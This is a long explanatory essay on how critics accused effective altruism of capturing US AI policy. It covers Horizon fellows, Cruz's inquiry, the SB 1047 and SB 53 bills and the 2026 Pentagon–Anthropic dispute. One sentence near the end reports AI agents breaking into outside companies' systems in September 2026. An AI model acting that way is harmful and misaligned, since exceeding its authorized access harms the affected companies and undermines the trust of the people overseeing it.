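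Politico's headline on 26 December called the lawmakers' letter a warning over an AI grant to a "tech-linked think tank", meaning RAND. The next day DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented it the same way. But the lawmakers had not named RAND, and they sent the letter two days before Politico published its article on RAND and the executive order, so that article cannot have prompted it, although the October one might have. The lawmakers' complaint was about scientific quality, and it would apply equally to weak research by people with no connection to effective altruism.

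In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were outraged by the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise NIST's "objectivity and integrity", and some were reportedly threatening to resign. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. He had also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky.

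VentureBeat's account relied on two anonymous sources, too few to establish how many employees objected. It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's main tasks, such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reproduces part of an Ars Technica article that treated the staff revolt as a rumor, though its headline called him a "doomer".

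Three months later Cruz cited Christiano's old job at OpenAI as an example of the close ties between officials and the companies that dominate AI. So some critics thought Christiano was too frightened of AI to be objective, while others thought he was too close to the companies building it. His past could support either worry, and NIST had good reason to ask him about conflicts of interest. But no one could tell from his beliefs or his former employer how he would judge a particular test.

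### From a footnote to a Senate investigation

The best evidence that Politico's reporting influenced politics is a footnote in a letter from Cruz. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies to ask which of their staff had outside funding. In the Commerce letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he said critics had raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders, and he cited Bordelon's article of 13 October 2023. He also cited a New York Post article from March 2024, whose headline claimed that the effective altruist movement was "secretly" placing followers at the heart of Biden's White House.

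The accusation grew as it was repeated. Politico had described a donor with ties to AI companies who paid for fellows. The Post added a claim of secrecy. Cruz concluded that, in effect, "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, and the committee announced his inquiry under the headline *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his grants raised a question about his financial interests. But he did not run an AI company, and Cruz offered no evidence that any AI company had directed the fellows' work.

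Cruz suspected that there were many such fellows, noting that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under Biden's order but had hired only 150 people for AI work. His letter listed four ways they could have managed this: hiring more staff, pausing other projects, giving existing employees extra duties, or bringing in fellows. The press release replaced the first three with an ellipsis, leaving the claim that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". Axios quoted this shortened version, which presented fellows as a necessity rather than one of four possibilities.

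Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent opponent of AI regulation, has called AI safety astroturf, meaning a campaign that rich backers disguise as a popular one. Bordelon's reporting partly supports this, since a few donors paid for much of the work. But Horizon was training policy staff and did not claim to be a popular movement. The label also implies that the people involved would not hold these opinions without the money, but many of them had worried about AI long before Horizon existed.

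### "Network", "doomer" and "cult"

Nobody seems to have published a systematic content analysis of this coverage. A few articles can show how the language varied, but they are too few and too different in kind for measuring either event's effect.

The movement's troubles soon became a familiar story. Seven weeks after Altman's firing, for example, Vanham (2024) described effective altruism's "Icarus-like rise and fall" in 2023. His Fortune article, *Effective altruism promises the greatest impact—but it has a fundamental flaw*, ran under a photograph of Sutskever and Altman.

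| Article | Published | How it described the movement or its people | Bankman-Fried or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | October 2022, before both events | Evidence-based giving by Silicon Valley's "nouveau riche" | Bankman-Fried as a donor |
| Lazzaro | October 2023, before the firing | "Covertly" wielding influence | OpenAI as a company tied to the funder |
| Matsakis | October 2023, before the firing | "Billionaire-backed" and a "bubble" | Bankman-Fried as an embarrassment |
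| The Chronicle of Philanthropy | November 2023, after the firing | An interview without a hostile label | OpenAI's crisis and its 2017 grant |
| Vanham | January 2024, after the firing | "Icarus-like rise and fall" | OpenAI's leaders in the photograph |
| Washington Examiner | November 2025, two years after the firing | A "small army of fellows" | Neither scandal |

Much of the hostile vocabulary was in use before the board fired Altman. Politico published an article in September 2023 about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping the British prime minister's AI plans, and it used "network" in its October headline. "Cult" appeared in Spiked nine days after the firing and again in a 2026 New York Post headline that called the movement "cult-like". *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* replied that nearly every sentence of the Post's article was wrong. Spiked and the Post use much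 stronger language than a trade publication, so the outlet may explain the use of "cult" better than the date does.

Coverage of OpenAI changed more clearly. In October 2023, Lazzaro treated it as one of the powerful companies that might gain from Open Philanthropy's influence. After the firing, many writers treated it as the movement's victim. The firing also gave people who wrote about the network a dramatic, well-known example. The Chronicle's interview about Horizon mentioned OpenAI's leadership crisis near the top, although Horizon had no part in it. When Cruz listed RAND's connections in September 2024, he included McCauley, who held a position at RAND, and noted that she had left OpenAI's board the previous November.

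### The Washington Examiner returns to Horizon

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, wrote about Horizon again on 6 November 2025. By its count, the institute had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also sent fellows to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

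In 2023, the critics Politico cited feared that the fellows would distract Congress from regulating technology companies. The Examiner wrote instead about limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. It found two fellows whose profiles mentioned work on such controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

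Banks had other reasons to want the bill, because people who see China as a military threat often favor the same controls. Horizon said its fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization". A source close to the institute added that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. His objection would apply even to fellows who disagreed with Moskovitz.

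The Examiner also noted that many fellows received permanent government jobs, and so kept their influence after Horizon stopped paying them. Horizon's supporters consider this the program's main achievement. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Once fellows take permanent government jobs, the government pays their salaries and their managers can judge their work like any other employee's.

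Eight days later, the same reporter, Robert Schmad, wrote about technology donors who funded a media fellowship, in an article listed by the Washington Examiner. The newspaper covered the Georgetown center again in April 2026. Its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from the center, which Matheny had founded. Buchanan went on to help design the limits on chip exports, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

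Matheny had hired Buchanan, whom he knew from the center. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, had provided almost all of the center's money, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time the two men joined the administration. But according to the records, the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

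## How was the charge used against AI legislation?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. A nonprofit with effective altruist funding had helped write it, so critics could connect the movement's money to a proposed law much more directly than they could through the fellows in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Opponents had spent months calling it an effective altruist project, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. A year later he signed a weaker bill that had two of the same three sponsors.

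### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed it that June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill applied to no existing model. Wiener said it would place no new duties on most AI startups or on anyone building products on other companies' models.

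Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to check whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass outside audits. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

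Wiener softened the bill in August, for example by removing the threat of perjury charges. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the changes to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 and the Senate passed it 30–9, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1.

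### Who sponsored it, and who paid them

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or promotes it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. Opponents of SB 1047 wrote mostly about one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organized the May 2023 statement on extinction that Altman signed. Open Philanthropy had given the Center about $10 million, according to Pirate Wires' *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers said the exchange had paid the Center $6.5 million in 2022.

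The other two sponsors fit the charge less well. Encode Justice, a youth group, began in 2020 by campaigning against the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and its donors included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Economic Security California Action belonged to an organization that another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, had helped to start and that was best known for promoting guaranteed incomes. Its main concern was monopoly. It told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed, and it supported the bill because the bill would have banned price discrimination.

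The roughly 40 registered supporters were also mixed. They included AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, as well as the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed the bill, adds the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a long-time effective altruist who is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman. The marriage connects SB 1047 to those directors, but it is not evidence that McCauley had anything to do with the bill.

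### "EA just doing EA things"

Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, opposed the bill. When someone posted a list of its supporters with ties to effective altruism, including groups that Jaan Tallinn had funded, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Fortune (2024)). His reply was about who supported the bill and gave no reason to think the bill was bad.

Other opponents made the argument explicitly. From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against SB 1047, warned that California risked "becoming captured to an extreme ideology" and named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz as donors who funded that ideology. Both men's organizations had given money to the Center for AI Safety. But Bankman-Fried was in jail and his fund had closed before Wiener wrote the bill, so readers could learn more from his name about the movement's reputation than about who was behind the bill.

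Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* described the bill as the work of a small world in which "doomers", mostly effective altruists, led almost all the groups working on AI policy. It called Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, the bill's "intellectual driving force" and said the Center had drafted the bill "in all but name". Calvin told Pirate Wires that the Center had set up its lobbying arm partly because Wiener had contacted it about AI policy.

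If that account is right, the Center had more influence over SB 1047 than RAND had over Biden's executive order, since it helped shape a whole bill. But Wiener had sought help, and he could reject what the Center offered. Legislators in California often introduce bills that outside groups, including businesses, have drafted. Both committees named the Center's lobbying arm as a sponsor in their published analyses, so the allegation of hidden influence is weak here.

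### Hendrycks's company

Pirate Wires had a stronger argument about private gain. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which Pirate Wires described as selling AI safety compliance. The company announced its public launch in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. The bill would have made large AI developers test their models and pay for outside audits. Hendrycks, whose organization was sponsoring the bill, therefore owned part of a company that might win customers because of it.

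Hendrycks responded by announcing he would give up his stake, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. The stake was worth about $20 million, according to a statement quoted on Astral Codex Ten. Giving it up would be odd for someone promoting the bill to get rich, although shares in a new private company may never be worth their estimated price. Still, he had held the stake while his organization worked on the bill, and legislators were entitled to know about it.

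Many of the bill's opponents had money at stake too. Fortune listed Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among them, and both invest in AI companies. No one could tell whether SB 1047 was a good law by looking at either side's financial interests.

### Objections that did not depend on the charge

Critics had reasons to oppose SB 1047 that did not depend on who had paid for it. One of the main disputes was over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models that startups and small businesses relied on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Developers feared they would have to build a "kill switch" into models that were already running on other people's computers. The Assembly committee replied that the duty to shut a model down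 applied only to copies under the developer's control.

The committee was more concerned about fine-tuning, in which other people train a model further after its release. Under the version of the bill it examined, the original developer would stay responsible for the result until somebody else had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. But the committee noted that a model's behavior can start to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as much. The committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under such conditions. It proposed letting the state adjust the threshold later.

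Liability was a related complaint. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *FLOOR ALERT* (2024), a letter to legislators before the final vote, an industry coalition compared AI developers to engine makers held responsible for every car that others built with their engines. The comparison overstated the bill, which by then required "reasonable care" and did not make developers guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. The coalition had a better point when it asked how much care would be enough if a developer could never entirely rule out a disaster.

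The coalition also predicted that high compliance costs would reach small companies and researchers, because they build on large models. Wiener responded by pointing to the $100 million threshold. A startup would not have to do the testing itself, but it might lose access to a model if the model's developer decided not to release it.

OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that he would ideally prefer that too, but Congress had not acted. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). He made the same case to fellow legislators at a hearing, where he called Congress "unfortunately paralyzed" (CalMatters transcript).

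Some opponents made the opposite accusation to Tan's, that SB 1047 was an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told both committees that the bill would entrench the largest developers. But Astral Codex Ten pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. The companies that supposedly stood to gain most were lobbying to defeat the bill, although a law can protect large companies that dislike it.

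### Where opponents made the charge

The charge was common on social media and in newsletters, but it is much harder to find in the documents that legislators and the governor had in front of them. The opponents' arguments in the two committees' analyses concerned vague definitions, cost, open models, liability and conflict with federal standards. The coalition's August letter used an engine analogy and quoted Nancy Pelosi calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", but it did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors' donors.

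The Chamber of Progress came closest to making this charge when it told the Senate committee that SB 1047 forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". This attacked the supporters' beliefs but didn't mention their funding. The committee answered that AI companies' own leaders, including Altman, had signed the statement on extinction. The committee's analysis does include the phrase "regulatory capture", in a warning from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill. The Institute feared that technology companies would gain influence over the bill's proposed public computing cluster by donating to it.

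Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, objected that there was little evidence for the bill, that it would harm open-source development, that its thresholds had no scientific basis, and that Congress should handle catastrophic risks. The newsletter From the New World later quoted her objections, said it would make explicit what she had only "implied", and blamed "Doomer billionaires" who paid the Center's salaries. None of her four objections mentioned billionaires, so the newsletter had turned an argument about the bill into one about its backers.

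Newsom (2024) did not mention effective altruism, the sponsors or their donors in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting. Industry groups had been making the argument about size since at least April, when they told the Senate committee that the bill wrongly equated a model's size with its risk.

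Newsom rejected much of what the bill's harshest critics believed. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state craft new rules. He probably would not have accepted the bill's main premise if he had thought the bill came from a fringe ideology.

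Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his public veto message. The one he gave is not wholly convincing, because a law that also covered small models would have cost startups more, which opponents also feared. Pressure from large companies and Pelosi, or a sincere preference for a different kind of law, could explain the veto even if the capture charge had no influence. The charge may have made it easier for people in the technology industry to dismiss the bill without reading it, but it did not stop the legislature from passing the bill by large majorities.

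The sponsors usually responded with arguments for the bill that relied less on extreme scenarios. Calvin told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people could support the bill because they worried about hackers, hostile states or biological weapons, without believing in an AI that "wakes up and kills everyone".

OpenAI's troubles were more useful to the bill's supporters. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to control AI companies. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the best-known such structure, and it had failed to remove Altman seven months earlier. Opponents could use the firing as a warning about effective altruists, but supporters could cite its failure as a reason not to let safety depend on a few directors whom staff and investors could overrule.

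### SB 53 and the same sponsors

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the most powerful models, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presented the bill as the successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's mandatory audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

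The sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and a newer group, the Secure AI Project (California Legislature (2025)). The Assembly passed the bill 45–7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Comparing the new bill with SB 1047 is the best available test of whether the charge sank the earlier bill. The two bills had the same author, the same governor and two of the same three sponsors, but the new one had much lighter requirements, and it passed. That suggests the content mattered more than the backers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the sponsor that opponents had attacked most, did not sponsor the new bill, and its absence could explain why the bill passed. But the lighter requirements addressed several objections to SB 1047 that a change of sponsor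 alone would not have addressed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its plan to restructure. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and said it wanted to know whether he was behind the nonprofits. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. The subpoena covered his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and said Musk did not fund Encode.

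Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

Like the capture charge, OpenAI's suspicion was that a rich man was secretly paying apparently independent advocates. In OpenAI's public explanation, that man was Musk, by then a competitor. Encode's brief made it reasonable to ask about Musk's money. It is less clear why a lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose required Encode's papers on a state safety bill. A small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer such a request even if it has nothing to hide.

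### The attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws could also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators were still negotiating a compromise at the end of June, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The compromise fell through, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

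The usual argument for overriding state AI laws was that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and help China, a version of the federal-authority objection to SB 1047. Advocates could make this argument without mentioning effective altruism. The charge became more prominent in October 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". He was right that Anthropic had supported at least one state AI law, SB 53.

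But most defenders of state laws had other concerns. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the House's proposal, which threatened laws on subjects such as faked sexual images and child protection. An effective altruist network could not plausibly have produced a 99–1 vote in a Senate that had passed no major AI safety law. After a second attempt failed late in 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

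### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman and former computer engineer, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version in December, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

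By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and a super PAC called Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

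Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. That argument is about which government should act, and it doesn't depend on any claim about effective altruism. Bores responded by talking about the group's own money, warning that its campaign would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry.

His supporters soon had industry money too. Groups that Anthropic partly funded spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million. This gave critics of AI safety a fair argument about private interests, because a company was helping to elect an author of the kind of law it favored. It also weakened any claim that a hidden network had imposed AI regulation on the industry, since part of the industry was openly paying to support it.

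Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the congressman whose seat they were seeking (Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending may not have caused it. The attacks made Bores nationally known and brought in donors who together spent more than the super PAC did. Heavy outside spending in his favor did not get Bores elected, just as it had not for Carrick Flynn in 2022.

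### Congress in late 2026

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most powerful AI models. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December, none had become law.

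The proposals differ in how much they demand of companies. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. SB 1047, which opponents had called extreme, had neither a licensing system nor a limit on capability growth.

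Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would have needed no license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

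Drafting rules for its own industry exposed Anthropic to a charge of regulatory capture in the economists' sense, and doing so confidentially made the charge more plausible. The ideological version of the charge fits the episode badly. If Anthropic and the safety groups were one network with one aim, they should have wanted roughly the same law, but the groups attacked the company's bill as soon as they could read it. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

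## How did effective altruism become a target of the Trump administration?

Anthropic had faced accusations of regulatory capture for a year by the time Politico published its bill. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said he was hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt startups. A company could do that for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone there believing in effective altruism.

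Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic agreed with the administration about much of AI policy and that startups were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers the complaint about startups fairly well, because the law burdens Anthropic but not most of its smaller rivals. Sacks could still argue that Anthropic's support for one state's law encouraged other states to pass stricter ones.

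By November, Sacks was blaming a network of rich effective altruists for making Americans distrust AI, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Differences in the two countries' politics and in how freely their newspapers can criticize technology could also help explain the gap. To support his claim, Sacks would have had to show that the donors' spending made Americans more negative about AI.

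He named Bankman-Fried as one of the network's backers, though the FTX Future Fund had closed three years earlier. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people were worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he was right, most of the public was not repeating the message the donors had paid for.

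### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and kill targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

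The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly using undisputed facts. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

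Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law would offer little protection against surveillance. A person could accept both arguments without any interest in effective altruism or the far future.

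Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats a supplier as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

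Amodei said on Thursday that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

Hegseth then blamed effective altruism by name. His post accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to "strong-arm" the military. He also mocked the company's "defective altruism", a pun that the left-wing magazine Current Affairs had used as a headline in 2022. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *Department of War*, a thread on the movement's forum, reproduces the post in full.

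This was the most serious form of the capture charge, because a cabinet member was claiming that an ideological company wanted control over the armed forces. There is little evidence of such control. The limits were contract terms, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits technically. The Pentagon could also buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

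Hegseth had a better case that Anthropic was acting on its beliefs. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and undermine its founding purpose. Effective altruists may well have helped form those values, but plenty of people outside the movement also oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Readers of the movement's forum disagreed about how to respond. One had "never been more proud" to be an effective altruist. Another warned that the movement now had a problem with "basically half the American political spectrum" and seemed determined to make it worse. A third pointed out that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because it thought the technology was not ready.

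### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

Michael had written the government's only justification, a four-page memo, after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had since abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after the military installed it. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. The court also noted that Michael's department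 kept negotiating after the announcements and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

Hegseth's post began by accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". Lin cited the word "arrogance" in concluding that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The post that brought effective altruism into the dispute thus helped Anthropic in court by making the government's motive look political.

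The other case went worse for Anthropic. In April, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the second label while it considered the case (order text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). At the hearing in May, two Trump-appointed judges seemed to think that distrust of the supplier and the unpredictability of AI were enough to justify the label. One of them, Neomi Rao, said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

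The panel upheld the label two to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had objected that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more freedom to decide which risks it would accept.

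On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

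In a separate confrontation in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as in effect a licensing system that might later cover other companies, and said the clash led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The administration had therefore already regulated one AI company quite severely when officials began their campaign against AI regulation in September.

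### September 2026

The campaign followed unusual warnings from the AI industry itself. In the first half of September, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems in several incidents, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development. Their agreement is hard to attribute to effective altruism, because two directors with ties to the movement had helped to fire Altman three years earlier, and Musk's company competes with Anthropic.

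Trump answered on Monday 14 September, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," he said. "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate", the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia, and to his impeachments, suggesting that his political enemies had invented the danger.

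The Pentagon soon named those enemies in a post on X that said "Americanism, not effective altruism" and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, repeated his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner reported all this on Tuesday 15 September, when the movement was obscure enough that he had to explain it to readers.

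Michael was the official who had negotiated with Amodei over autonomous weapons and written the memo that Lin found weak. His hostility to effective altruism may be sincere, but he had a reason to present Anthropic's objections as coming from a strange ideology, since the appeals court was still considering whether the Pentagon had treated the company fairly.

On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the posts as an administration campaign that cast effective altruists "as the enemy". The article was illustrated with the Pentagon's post, which Gold treated as part of a wider effort.

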